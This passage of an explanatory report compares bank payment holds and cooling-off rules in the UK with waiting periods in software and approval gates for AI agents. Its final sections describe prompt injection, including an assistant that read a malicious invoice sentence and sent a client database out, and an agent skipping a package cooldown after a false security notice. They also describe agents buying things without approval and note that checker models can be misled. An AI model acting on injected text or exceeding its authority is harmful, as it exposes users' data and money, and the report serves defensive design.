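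Banks had asked whether they could use the delay to talk a customer out of paying. They pointed out that someone who trusts a fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another bank. The FCA answered that the rule doesn't stop a bank from trying to dissuade the customer from paying another way, either during the delay or after a refusal. But the legal purpose of the delay is still to decide whether to make the payment, so a bank that has found the payment to be genuine can't keep holding it because it thinks the customer is making a bad investment.

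The case is harder if, by Wednesday, the bank is still suspicious but has found no further evidence. Respondents asked the FCA what to do then, and it replied only that a delay doesn't change the conditions for refusing a payment. After *Philipp*, a bank therefore needs to make sure in advance that its contract lets it refuse in such a case.

The receiving bank may have the evidence that would settle the matter, such as whether its customer opened the account last week and has emptied it after every deposit. The FCA's draft guidance said that the two banks should share information about delayed payments. Respondents complained that they had no shared system or specific legal framework for doing so, and the FCA weakened the wording to encourage sharing instead. Data protection law still limits what the banks can exchange.

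A business larger than a "micro-enterprise", the smallest legal category of business, may agree with its bank that the longer delay won't apply to its payments. HM Treasury didn't let micro-enterprises opt out because they have little bargaining power against a bank. Consumers and charities can't opt out either.

The business opt-out is less dangerous than a waiver signed in the middle of a sale, because a company can agree to it when it opens its account, before any fraudster is involved, and the bank has to consent. But a company that opts out is without the protection if someone later impersonates its chief executive and demands an urgent transfer.

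### Objections from open-banking firms

The strongest complaints came from firms that arrange payments between other people's accounts. In open banking, a shopper can let such a firm instruct her bank to pay a shop directly, without a card. The firm doesn't hold the money, so it depends on her bank to make the payment and report its status.

Suppose she buys a £900 laptop this way and her bank delays the payment. She thinks she has paid, but the shop receives no money, assumes the sale has failed and sells the laptop to someone else. The £900 arrives four business days later. The open-banking firm couldn't have canceled the payment in the meantime, and if nobody had told it about the delay, it couldn't have warned the shop.

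In *EMA response to GC24/5* (2024), the Electronic Money Association, a trade body for payment firms, asked the FCA to exempt open-banking payments to merchants. If the FCA refused, the association wanted banks to notify the open-banking firm and the customer at the same time. Some other respondents opposed compulsory notices, which they said would add to the time pressure on banks and might alert a customer under suspicion.

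The FCA said its guidance couldn't exempt a type of payment that the law included. It also didn't require banks to notify open-banking firms, though it promised to consider the idea in its wider work on open banking. It said banks should treat these payments like any others unless they have objective, documented reasons not to. That should stop banks from routinely delaying payments arranged by a competitor, but it doesn't help the shop with the laptop.

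Fraudsters can set up as merchants too, so an exemption would have given them a reason to steer victims toward the one kind of transfer that a bank couldn't hold for longer.

The Electronic Money Association also objected to how much banks must tell customers. It feared that a deceived customer would pass the bank's reasons on to the fraudster, who would then change his methods. The risk is real, since Moritz's callers and the Philipps' caller both directed what their victims told the bank. But a customer who hears only that her payment is "under review" learns nothing that would help her question the caller's story. The FCA continued to expect banks to explain their reasons.

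### The Consumer Panel's conditions

The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2024), which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, supported the new power, the test of reasonable grounds and the four-day limit. It also accepted that banks shouldn't have to pay for lost opportunities, provided that customers can easily reach the bank and show that a payment is genuine, the bank then releases the money immediately, and somebody checks that banks follow the guidance.

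The FCA's guidance partly meets the first condition by saying that a bank will probably need branch staff, a telephone line or some other way for customers to talk to a person in real time. The Electronic Money Association had argued that firms with "digitally savvy" customers could manage without a call center. That may be true for someone who only needs to send an invoice, but a person on the phone with a fraudster needs someone who can ask questions and respond to her answers.

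The Consumer Panel also wanted providers to report how often they delayed payments, and the FCA to analyze complaints. The figures could help identify banks that delay too readily, as well as banks whose accounts fraudsters often use to receive money. The FCA chose instead to collect data informally from firms at first and consult later on a permanent system. It expects each bank to record the grounds for every delay, its length, the value of the payment, whether the bank paid or refused, and whether it had identified the customer as vulnerable.

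### The rule in 2026

The rule was unchanged as of August 9, 2026, the date to which the government's legislation website had updated the *Payment Services Regulations 2017*. A 2025 amendment to the regulations dealt with how providers end contracts with customers and did not change the payment-delay rule (HM Treasury, 2025).

A larger reform may move or replace the rule. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on July 14, the government asks which parts of the 2017 Regulations should stay in legislation and which the FCA should take over. If the FCA took over the payment delay, it could later adjust the four-day limit or the notice requirements without new legislation. The consultation mentions the delay as a recent reform and doesn't propose a different length. The government is also considering whether banks should give open-banking firms better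 information about the status of payments, which could solve the laptop shop's problem.

The consultation also asks how the rules on consent and liability should adapt to AI agents that make payments for customers. The 2024 rule requires fraud by someone other than the payer, but it doesn't require the fraudster to have deceived the payer personally. A bank could therefore probably hold a payment that an agent ordered after receiving a fake invoice, provided that the customer had validly authorized the agent to pay. The government may have to settle whether a general instruction to an agent counts as such authorization.

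## What payment holds stop, miss and cost: evidence from 2024 to 2026

Compulsory reimbursement and the longer payment delay both began in October 2024, so a fall in fraud after that month could be due to either. The Payment Systems Regulator hired Frontier Economics to evaluate its reimbursement rules and its publication of firms' fraud figures. The resulting study, *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), treats the payment-delay rule only as background. But Frontier also asked payment providers whether they had begun holding payments, how criminals had responded and what the changes had meant for honest customers.

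### A 21 percent fall without a control group

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment providers and based its main estimate on 19 of them, which carry 95 percent of Faster Payments transactions. It compared losses from April to December 2023, before the regulator settled the final reimbursement rules, with losses from October 2024 to September 2025, the first year of reimbursement. It treated the nine months in between separately because firms were already preparing for reimbursement.

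The researchers dated each scam by the day the victim paid. They counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that recent months wouldn't look better just because fewer victims had come forward. In 2023 these scams accounted for 80 percent of the losses that victims eventually reported. Losses peaked every summer, so they also used a statistical model to adjust for the season.

They found that losses had fallen by £6.1 million a month, or 21 percent, equivalent to £73 million a year. With different assumptions about when firms began preparing, the monthly fall ranged from £5.5 million to £7 million. The public was also sending more money through Faster Payments, so losses fell by a larger percentage relative to the amount sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million.

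The reimbursement rules applied to all the providers at once, so there was no control group. The estimate assumes that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rules. Frontier Economics thinks it would probably have grown, because people make more payments online and criminals have better AI tools. In that case the policy achieved more than the estimate suggests, though it achieved less if criminals were already turning to other kinds of fraud.

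Differences between providers give some evidence that reimbursement mattered. The five providers whose customers had sent the largest share of their money to fraudsters cut that share by 43 to 88 percent. Among the five with the smallest share, results ranged from a 36 percent fall to a 64 percent rise. Providers with a lot of fraud had the most to gain from preventing it. But chance may explain part of the pattern, since a provider that had an unusually bad nine months in 2023 would probably have improved anyway.

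### Why UK Finance's figures rose

UK Finance, meanwhile, reported that APP fraud losses rose by 19 percent, from £484 million in 2024 to £576 million in 2025. Its figures differ mainly because it counts a loss when the provider closes the victim's claim.

Suppose a man sends money to a fake investment firm in March 2024 and discovers the fraud in September 2025. UK Finance would count his loss in 2025 if his bank closed the claim that year. Frontier Economics would assign it to March 2024 but exclude it because he took more than six months to report it. Frontier cites figures from Refundee, a firm that handles victims' claims, which suggest that investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light. Many of the claims that providers closed in 2025 therefore involved payments victims made before either reform began.

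When the researchers sorted their own data by claim date, they found a rise similar to UK Finance's, so the two datasets are consistent. But slow reporting of investment scams can't explain the whole rise, because even without those scams, UK Finance's figure for claims was 21 percent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Romance scam victims also take a long time to come forward, and fraud may have increased after September 2025, when the evaluation data end.

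The number of fraudulent payments averaged 39,600 a month in the 2023 period and 34,700 in the first year of reimbursement. But it had climbed to 44,600 in June 2025, so the 21 percent fall in losses may not last.

### How much did holds contribute?

Of the 23 payment providers that told Frontier Economics what they had done about fraud since April 2023, eight had introduced holds for high-risk payments. Twenty had improved their monitoring, about 15 had changed their warnings, and about 12 were talking to more customers. These counts are approximate because the researchers had to classify free-text answers.

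Six of the 12 firms that hadn't previously committed to reimbursing victims reported new or changed delays, compared with two of the 11 that had committed. The committed group had less need for new measures because many of its members already had well-developed systems for stopping suspicious payments.

One firm that was new to reimbursement expected it to cost £15 million to £20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm began holding payments that its fraud system flagged so that staff could investigate before releasing them. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. But the firm also introduced new detection models, clearer warnings and closer monitoring of incoming payments, and the forecast may have been too high, so this case doesn't show how much the holds saved.

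Some of the other measures work without delay. One bank's app now shows on its home screen whether the bank is really calling the customer. The bank told Frontier Economics that this feature and new detection rules had helped cut reports of bank-impersonation scams by more than 70 percent. Someone in Carol Ann Moritz's position could check such a screen during the call.

A customer who cancels a payment during a hold keeps all her money, which is a clear advantage over trying to recover it later. In the first year of reimbursement, receiving providers returned an amount equal to only 16 percent of the value of claims. Victims' banks got some or all of the money back in 28 percent of cases.

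One large bank spent £3.6 million expanding its capacity to prevent authorised push payment (APP) fraud and now detects 53 percent of the money in attempted scams before the payment is complete. It can't hold the rest because it doesn't detect those scams in time. APP fraud is hard to spot partly because a bank transfer carries less information than a card payment.

### Smaller payments

Some providers told Frontier Economics that after they tightened their controls on large transfers, fraudsters began asking victims to make several smaller ones. The average number of payments per scam rose from its usual 1.7 to 2 in July 2025, and the average fraudulent payment fell from £779 to £749.

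Payment splitting is only one possible reason for these changes. Two types of scam that usually involve small payments also increased. Purchase scams, in which the victim pays for something that never arrives, rose by more than 10 percent. Advance-fee scams, in which a criminal promises a job or a large sum of money in return for a fee, rose to about two and a half times their earlier number.

A bank can counter payment splitting by adding up a customer's payments to each recipient, but it can do much less about a single £150 payment for shoes that don't exist. One provider described prevention of such scams as "almost non-existent". Checking every small payment to a stranger would overwhelm staff and annoy many honest customers.

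Doorstep fraud causes a different problem, because it can be hard to tell whether a builder deceived the customer or just did poor work. Suppose a bank holds a customer's payment and calls her. She truthfully says that she has met the builder and that he has started on the roof. The bank may still be unable to find out whether the roof needed repairing.

Criminals also learn quickly what banks are checking for. One provider said fraudsters catch up with changes to its systems "within a couple of days". Frontier Economics cites a study of 1.19 million posts on underground forums, which found that criminals talk more about ways around anti-fraud technology after firms introduce it.

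### Payments abroad and in cryptocurrency

The 2024 delay rule covers only payments within the United Kingdom, so a criminal can avoid it by having the victim send money abroad. Consumers' losses to international APP fraud were fairly steady from 2020 to 2023, but then rose from an estimated £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The number of cases rose from 3,200 to 11,900 over the same two years.

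The timing suggests that closer checks on British accounts drove some criminals to use foreign ones. Frontier Economics says it can't tell from its figures whether this happened or the increase would have occurred anyway. Better checks on outgoing payments may even have prevented some international fraud. If the whole £39 million increase were fraud displaced from British accounts, it would offset more than half of the £73 million fall.

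Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The reimbursement rules don't cover these payments, so banks have less financial reason to hold them, although some block or restrict them. But the losses were growing before the regulator finalized the rules, and they fell slightly after reimbursement began. The general growth of cryptocurrency probably explains part of the increase. Many providers also included these scams in their main figures, so subtracting the whole increase from the £73 million would count some losses twice.

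There was less sign that criminals had switched to other kinds of fraud. Losses to unauthorized fraud, in which a thief uses someone's card or account without permission, were £709 million in 2023 and £703 million in 2025.

### Customers who insist on paying

Some customers still want to pay after their bank tells them it suspects a scam. Providers told Frontier Economics in interviews that this is a particular problem in romance and investment scams. Experienced staff may call a customer several times and talk for hours without convincing her. The interviews don't show how often this happens.

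A coached customer may also lie to the bank, as the Philipps did at the fraudster's request. The bank may need evidence from another firm, such as reports about the receiving account, to detect the lie.

But Frontier Economics found that providers still share little information in real time. A data-sharing system is of little use until many firms join, and it may cost smaller firms a lot compared with what they gain. Attempts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

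A customer whose bank refuses a payment can also go to another bank. Suppose a fraudster tells her to open an account elsewhere, move £20,000 into it and pay him from there. Her first bank sees a transfer to an account in her own name. The second doesn't know her habits, or that the first bank refused to pay him. Regulators call this a multi-step fraud. Singapore's rule on emptying accounts would slow the first transfer because it doesn't exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts, but it would also delay people who are changing banks.

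### What holds cost honest customers

A man in New Zealand asked his bank to transfer $500,000 so he could buy gold, and the bank refused because it feared a scam. He complained that the exchange rate had changed during the delay, making the gold more expensive. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme, which handles complaints against the country's banks, rejected this part of his complaint, finding that the bank was entitled to refuse the payment while it checked for fraud. He accepted the bank's offer of $1,500 for the way it had explained the delay.

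The ombudsman, Nicola Sladden, said that such checks could be seen as a small sacrifice to avoid a scam, but the sacrifice may not have been small for this customer. If the exchange rate had moved against him by only 1 percent, he would have had to pay another $5,000. He would have borne that loss himself under the British rule too.

An account freeze can last much longer than a hold under the 2024 rule. Loc (2026), in *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account*, reports that the digital bank Revolut froze an Oxfordshire couple's £37,000 house deposit during what it called a "routine security review". It suspended the wife's account for nearly three weeks when they needed the money to complete their purchase.

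It is unclear how many honest customers have had similar trouble. Payment providers didn't give Frontier Economics comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it held more payments after reimbursement began, but that it had since learned to resolve cases faster and flag fewer genuine payments.

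The Financial Ombudsman Service told researchers that it received relatively few complaints about payment delays. Some customers are grateful when they learn why the bank delayed their payment. Others may be annoyed but not bother to complain once the money has gone through.

Payment holds burden some customers more than others. One provider said it concentrated on older customers with large balances and people less comfortable with technology. This spares most customers, but older customers who aren't being cheated may have to justify their payments more often than younger ones. Businesses worry about delays too, because one held transfer can leave a whole staff unpaid.

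### When is a hold worth its cost?

A simple rule can compare the fraud that a hold prevents with the trouble it causes. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is fraudulent, *s* the chance that a hold stops a fraudulent payment, *L* the amount the victim would lose, and *c* the cost of the delay to an honest customer. On average, a hold saves *p* × *s* × *L* and costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. It is worthwhile if

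*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of fraud that justifies a hold:

*p* > *c* / (*s* × *L* + *c*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a fraudulent payment would cost the victim £5,000, a hold stops half of such payments, and each delay costs an honest customer £50. A hold then breaks even when the chance that a payment is fraudulent is £50 / (£2,500 + £50), or about 2 percent.

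For example, if a bank holds 1,000 payments of which 20 are fraudulent, it stops ten frauds and saves £50,000. The holds cost the other 980 customers £49,000 in total, so they are barely worthwhile. If only ten of the 1,000 payments are fraudulent, the holds save £25,000 but cost the other 990 customers £49,500.

The table shows how the break-even point changes with the assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Loss (*L*) | Chance the hold works (*s*) | Cost to an honest payer (*c*) | Break-even chance of fraud |
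|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment | £5,000 | 50% | £50 | 2% |
| Small payment | £750 | 50% | £50 | 12% |
| Coached victim | £5,000 | 10% | £50 | 9% |
| Urgent payment | £5,000 | 50% | £500 | 17% |

The small-payment case shows why splitting a payment helps criminals. If a victim sends £9,000 at once, a hold is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is just over 1 percent. If she sends it in 12 payments of £750 and the bank judges each one separately, a hold is worthwhile only when the chance reaches 12 percent. The bank should therefore consider the total she is likely to send, not just the current payment.

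A bank can also justify more holds by making them work better. If its staff can persuade half of coached victims instead of a tenth, the break-even chance falls from 9 percent to 2 percent. But if those conversations cost the bank £25 in staff time for each held payment, the break-even chance in the large-payment case rises to about 3 percent.

Very few payments are anywhere near this likely to be fraudulent. Frontier Economics counted 90 fraudulent payments per million (0.009 percent) sent through Faster Payments in the year after reimbursement began. For a hold to be worthwhile in the large-payment case, a bank's detection system would have to find payments more than 200 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average one.

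Delaying every payment would do much worse. If the average fraud loss is £749 and the delay stops half of frauds, it would save about 3 pence per payment. It would be worthwhile only if waiting cost the average honest customer less than that. Delaying all large payments to new recipients makes more sense, because fraud is probably more common among them.

The rule leaves out some effects of fraud. In a survey that Frontier Economics cites, 85 percent of victims reported long-term effects such as anxiety or loss of trust, which reimbursement doesn't undo. Counting that harm would justify holding payments that are less likely to be fraudulent. But a hold prevents less harm overall if the fraudster moves on to another victim.

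A bank's break-even point may be lower than the public's. If the sending bank would have to reimburse half of the £5,000 but would owe an honest customer only a £12 late fee, and inquiries cost nothing, its break-even chance is about 1 percent. At chances between 1 and 2 percent, the bank gains from the hold, but honest customers lose more than the hold saves.

The evaluation's main comparison of costs and benefits also omits the cost to honest customers. Frontier Economics set the £73 million fall in fraud against £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs to providers, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If each delay cost the customer £50, an additional 580,000 delays to genuine payments a year would cancel even the £29 million benefit. That many delays would affect about one in every 8,000 Faster Payments.

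## Waiting periods in software and early tests with AI agents

Delaying every bank transfer would probably be too disruptive, but hardly anyone is in a hurry to destroy an encryption key, and an owner who deletes one by mistake may lose years of data. Delaying every key deletion therefore makes sense even if very few are mistakes.

### At least a week to delete a key

Businesses encrypt much of the data they keep online, and nobody can read it without the key. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, stores such keys for its customers. Once AWS deletes a key, the data encrypted with it is usually lost for good, so when a customer asks to delete one, AWS waits 7 to 30 days before doing it. The customer chooses the length of the wait, which is 30 days by default.

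The key stops working as soon as someone schedules the deletion. AWS logs the request, and the customer can set an alarm that goes off if a person or program tries to use the key. AWS deletes the key when the wait ends unless the customer cancels before then.

The wait also lets the customer find out what breaks without the key while there is still time to restore it. Suppose an engineer schedules a deletion on the 10th, not knowing that the payroll program needs the key on the 28th. With a 30-day wait, payroll fails on the 28th, the alarm goes off and he cancels the deletion. If the wait were seven days, the key would already have been gone for eleven days when payroll failed. AWS doesn't track how much data a customer has encrypted with each key, so a failure like this may be his first warning.

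The waiting period doesn't reveal every use of a key. Some keys have a public half that other people can download and use to encrypt messages on their own computers, and they can keep doing so during the wait. AWS can't detect this or tell them that anything has changed, and nobody will be able to decrypt their messages once the key is deleted.

This design also works well in emergencies, real or invented. Suppose a caller persuades the engineer to destroy the key immediately by saying that a thief is using it to read customer records. Scheduling the deletion blocks further use of the key in AWS at once, which is the only urgent step. If the caller was lying, the company suffers an outage but keeps its data. The American doorstep rule needed an exception for emergencies because a family with a broken furnace had no temporary measure to rely on while it waited. AWS needs no such exception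 because it immediately blocks use of the key, which can be reversed, and delays only the permanent deletion.

### An hour's wait on a stolen iPhone

A thief who sees someone type her passcode and then steals her phone could use the passcode to change her account password and lock her out. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a one-hour delay meant to prevent this. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone changing the account password must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass a second check. The same applies to changing the phone's passcode or registering a new face or fingerprint.

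Apple (2025) says the passcode can't replace these checks, so a thief who knows it still can't make the changes. Meanwhile, the owner can mark the phone as lost from another device.

AWS deletes the key when the wait ends unless someone has objected, whereas Apple makes the change after its hour only if the owner passes the second check. This makes it harder for a robber to force the owner to help, because he has to keep her with him for the hour. Time locks created a similar difficulty for gangs who kidnapped cashiers.

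Away from familiar places, the thief must also wait an hour to turn the protection off. Singapore's banks closed a similar gap when they delayed changes to customers' phone numbers. But by default the delay doesn't apply in familiar places, which can include the café where the thief takes the phone if the owner regularly uses it there. She may then have no protection unless she has chosen to require the delay everywhere. The thief can also still use the passcode to make purchases through Apple Pay.

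### Waiting for someone else to find the malware

Most software includes packages, ready-made components that other people publish in online registries. Many developers use automatic tools that watch for new versions and propose each update. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains how attackers take advantage of this. In September 2025, an attacker tricked a developer into giving away a login for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The attacker then published malicious versions of more than a dozen packages that together had over 2 billion downloads a week. The code altered cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any browser app that loaded it. The malicious versions were available for only about two hours, but an automatic tool can propose a new version within minutes.

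A package cooldown makes the tool ignore a new version until it has been public for a set time. Unlike a bank that holds a payment, the developer doesn't have to investigate anything during the wait, because security companies and other developers examine new versions anyway. If they find malware in a version, the registry removes that version before the wait is over.

The waits vary widely. *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of these tools, lists two hours for automatic extension updates in the code editor VS Code and 21 days for automatic upgrades from the security company Snyk. The package manager pnpm waits one day by default because registries usually remove malware within hours, according to its *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. GitHub announced on July 14 in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) that its update tool, Dependabot,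 now waits three days by default.

The people who chose these waits could consult a record of past attacks, unlike HM Treasury when it set its four-day payment limit. William Woodruff, a leading advocate of cooldowns, examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and says that a cooldown could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious versions. Willison adds in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that developers who install updates automatically on the day of release run the greatest risk.

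Both sets of cases include only attacks that have been discovered. They leave out any backdoor that is still hidden, so the figures probably understate how long attacks last. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against malicious code that lies dormant or against a developer who sabotages his own package.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers used the cooldown feature before GitHub made it the default. Of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, 135 (about 9 percent) adopted a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Among the projects that kept a cooldown, 64.3 percent of the general delays lasted seven days.

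Many developers settled on a week, and some may have done so just to clear an automated warning rather than because of evidence about attacks. Tanaka and colleagues found that 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security followed a warning from a program that checks for risky settings. One such program, zizmor, flags any cooldown shorter than seven days by default.

A small mistake can also leave a project with no cooldown. One project in the study got no delay because it wrote "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4", which Dependabot requires. According to the survey of tools, Dependabot also measures the age of some components from when the developer finished the code rather than when they released it. A version finished 100 days ago and published yesterday would pass a seven-day cooldown immediately.

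*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install the new version and discover any malware. If only victims discovered malware, and everyone waited a week, the damage would just happen a week later. The objection is weaker where specialists scan new packages without waiting for anyone to be harmed, as pnpm says several companies do. A registry can also make everyone wait. The Ruby package server gem.coop has an experimental option that holds back new versions for 48 hours, whatever tool the developer uses.

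Security fixes need an exception, since a developer who waits a week for one leaves a known vulnerability unpatched. Dependabot proposes them immediately. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts its cooldown when the developer's current version has a public security warning or has been withdrawn by its publisher. An attacker can't skip the wait just by calling his own release an urgent fix, because the warning has to be about the old version.

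Bundler, a Ruby tool, lets the user set the wait to zero in the installation command. An AI agent that can run commands could do the same. If it read a convincing notice that a malicious new version fixed a dangerous flaw, it might skip the wait and install that version.

### How a false emergency reaches an agent

Fraudsters had to telephone Carol Ann Moritz, but someone who wants to mislead an AI agent can put a false story in a web page or document that the agent will read while it works. In this technique, called prompt injection, the agent mistakes an outsider's text for an instruction it should follow.

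*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), a proposal for making agents safer, mentions a large company whose AI assistant read a supplier's invoice containing one malicious sentence and then sent the company's client database to an outside server. Fokou doesn't name the company, so the story is hard to check. If it is accurate, a right to cancel would not have helped, because nobody could have taken the data back.

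Agents can also do serious things that nobody asked for. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) warn that an agent may send a freedom-of-information request to a government agency or buy something without approval. They built the Magentic-UI system to let people work with agents and to study how to oversee them.

An employee about to do something drastic often has a manager or colleague who might ask why. Government departments also have insider-risk programs to investigate signs that their own people may cause harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that these programs define insiders as humans and so may not cover AI systems. An agent could have the same access to records as an employee, with no one responsible for questioning how it uses them.

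Constant supervision would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that checks should come before actions that are serious and hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the user, because asking for approval after the agent has paid a bill or sent a message is too late.

### Gates that wait for an answer

*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, describes one developer's agent that asked for confirmation before running a function to delete a policy. Nine of the 35 participants restricted which data their agents could reach and which tools they could use. Another participant replaced a flexible agent with a fixed sequence of steps. Such restrictions also work when nobody is available to approve an action, but they block legitimate uses of a tool along with harmful ones.

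Magentic-UI tries to keep the number of questions down by sorting actions according to whether the user could undo them. It works as follows:

1. The user describes a task, and the system proposes a plan. Nothing happens until the user has accepted it, with or without changes.
2. The system begins the task. Its developers have labeled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible.
3. If the label is "never", as for scrolling down a page, the action goes ahead.
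4. If the label is "always", as for uploading a file, the system asks the user to approve or refuse.
5. If the label is "maybe", as for clicking a button, a language model looks at the proposed action and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

Many decisions depend on the fifth step, because an agent on the web does much of its work by clicking buttons. A click might show the next page of search results or place a £900 order. A label that covers all clicks doesn't separate the two, so the model has to judge each one. If it wrongly treats the order as harmless, the user never sees a question about it. A web page that has misled the agent might also mislead the model that checks the agent's actions.

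If the user has set up a list of approved websites, the system also needs her permission before it visits a site that isn't on it. This check doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so a false emergency that sends the agent to an unlisted payment site would trigger it, however persuasive the story.

An approval gate holds an action until the user says yes, but she may do that two seconds after being asked, without taking time to think. Parminder's bank showed how easily a person under pressure clicks "Continue". A fixed delay guarantees time to think, but the action may go ahead when the delay ends without anyone having looked at it.

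Apple requires a check, an hour's wait and then another check. A developer could apply the same idea to an agent that is about to erase a database. The user would have to approve the deletion twice, an hour apart, so a stranger who had rushed her into the first approval would have to keep her convinced until the second. This would be a minor inconvenience if the agent erased databases twice a year, but unbearable if it needed approval for every file.

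### When silence means no

The user may also fail to answer, perhaps because she is asleep. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system called PunkGo that can treat her silence as a refusal. PunkGo mainly keeps a record of everything an agent does on someone's computer, in a form that reveals later tampering, but it can also hold particular actions for a person to review.

The user writes rules for which actions need review, based on the type of action and the files or other targets it affects. When a proposed action matches a rule, PunkGo records the request and holds it. The agent can do other work in the meantime. If the user approves, PunkGo checks the agent's permissions again, since they may have changed during the wait, before letting the action through. If she refuses, PunkGo blocks the action. She can also set a time limit, after which PunkGo treats an unanswered request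 as refused.

Refusing by default when the owner doesn't respond is the opposite of Singapore's 24-hour hold, under which the bank sends the money if the customer does nothing. A fraudster who deceives an agent while its owner is away gains nothing by waiting. But refusing by default can also do harm. If the agent has found a real leak of customer data and needs approval to shut down the server, the leak continues until the owner wakes up.

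Zhang also wanted to discourage agents from testing the limits with repeated requests. Each agent has a budget of what Zhang calls energy, which limits how much work it can do. When a request is refused or expires, the agent loses 20 percent of the energy the action would have used. In one test, an agent with 1,000 units requested an action that would have used 15, and the refusal reduced its budget to 997.

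With that charge, the agent could make 329 such requests before it had too little left for another. The charge protects the computer from an endless stream of requests, but a person who had to answer more than 300 of them might start approving without reading. To protect that person's attention, a developer would need a much higher charge or a separate limit on requests.

A more serious problem is that the hold can begin after the agent has acted. The agent edits a file or runs a program itself, then submits the result to PunkGo. As Zhang puts it, "the actor acts, the kernel records" (the kernel is PunkGo's central component). An agent working in that order would already have deleted the data when the hold began. To prevent the deletion, other software would have to make the agent submit its request first and block it from acting until it had an answer.

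### Undoing an action instead of delaying it

Fokou's system, Parallax, addresses that problem by separating the part that decides from the part that acts. The language model can only propose an action. A separate program checks the proposal, using fixed rules for most cases and a second language model for some of the harder ones. If the proposal passes, another component carries it out. An attacker who gains complete control of the first model still has to get past the checks.

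Parallax also saves a copy of the data, called a snapshot, before a destructive action so that the user can restore it. As with a cooling-off period, the action takes effect at once and the user can reverse it later. Because the user does not have to wait, snapshots are practical for actions that an agent performs hundreds of times a day.

But restoring a snapshot helps only with changes to things the user controls. Suppose an agent believes a false warning about hackers, emails 10,000 customer records to a "safe" address and then deletes the originals. The snapshot brings back the originals, but the fraudster still has his copy. Shi and DiFranzo similarly note that someone can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public. Payments, messages and reports to the police therefore have to be checked before the agent sends them.

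A snapshot can also fail if the agent can delete it, so Parallax keeps the component that saves the data separate from the agent. Someone still has to notice the damage while the copy exists, just as a buyer has to cancel within the three-day cooling-off period.

| Device | Example | When does the action take effect? | What if nobody responds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | AWS key deletion | After 7 to 30 days, though the key stops working at once | AWS deletes the key |
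| Delay with a second check | iPhone security delay | After an hour and another face or fingerprint check | The setting stays as it was |
| Approval gate | Magentic-UI | When the user approves | The action doesn't go ahead |
| Gate with a time limit | PunkGo | When the user approves, if the agent asks first | PunkGo refuses the request |
| Snapshot | Parallax | At once, if it passes the checks | The change stands |

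### What the first tests measured

Fokou tested Parallax on the assumption that an attacker had full control of the agent. The test left out the language model and sent 280 harmful requests directly to the checking program. With its normal settings, Parallax blocked 98.9 percent of them and, by Fokou's account, no legitimate requests. With the strictest settings, it blocked every harmful request.

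These are good results, but Fokou designed both the system and the test. The results also concern actions that a program can recognize as harmful, whereas someone faking an emergency often asks for something that would be right if the story were true. An instruction to erase a customer's records could come from the customer, who may be entitled to ask for it, or from an impersonator. The command looks the same in both cases, so the checking program would need to find out who sent it.

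Zhang's tests of PunkGo confirmed that the system recorded both the request for a hold and the person's response, and measured how quickly it processed them. The timing came from only eight trials and left out the time a person takes to decide. The tests show that the hold mechanism works as software, but not whether a reviewer would spot a fraudulent request.

Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on standard sets of tasks, such as searching for hotels online. They removed the user from these automated runs, so the scores measure how well the system completes tasks alone, not how well a person at the approval gate would catch its mistakes. The researchers studied real users and resistance to attacks separately.

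To find out whether a pause itself helps, a researcher would have to test it separately from the review that usually comes with it. The researcher could present a false emergency to four groups of agents. One group would have no safeguard, one would have to wait an hour before acting, one would get an immediate review by someone with independent information, and one would have both the wait and the review. If the agents that only waited did as much harm as those with no safeguard, the pause would be useful only for giving a reviewer time. The test would also need some real emergencies, because otherwise a system that blocked every drastic action would get a perfect score.

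Public documents give outsiders little information for comparing the safeguards in existing agent systems. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly showed which tools agents could use, but only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop an action, and only two showed how to recover from a bad one. Developers may have safeguards that they don't describe in public. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that gave a lot of detail about how agents run, so a typical description probably reveals even less.

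## Does the model fit AI agents?

Until someone runs such a test, experience with people is the best available guide to what a delay might do for an agent. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of cooling-off laws or payment holds with safeguards for AI agents, so this comparison is new and rests more on argument than on experiments. The nearest proposals draw on other practices. *Time-Delayed Execution*, an unsigned design guide, recommends a short countdown before an agent's high-impact actions, like the few seconds Gmail gives people to take back an email. The article *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* borrows a practice from careful company treasurers, who send a tiny payment first and wait for the recipient to confirm it through a separate, trusted channel.

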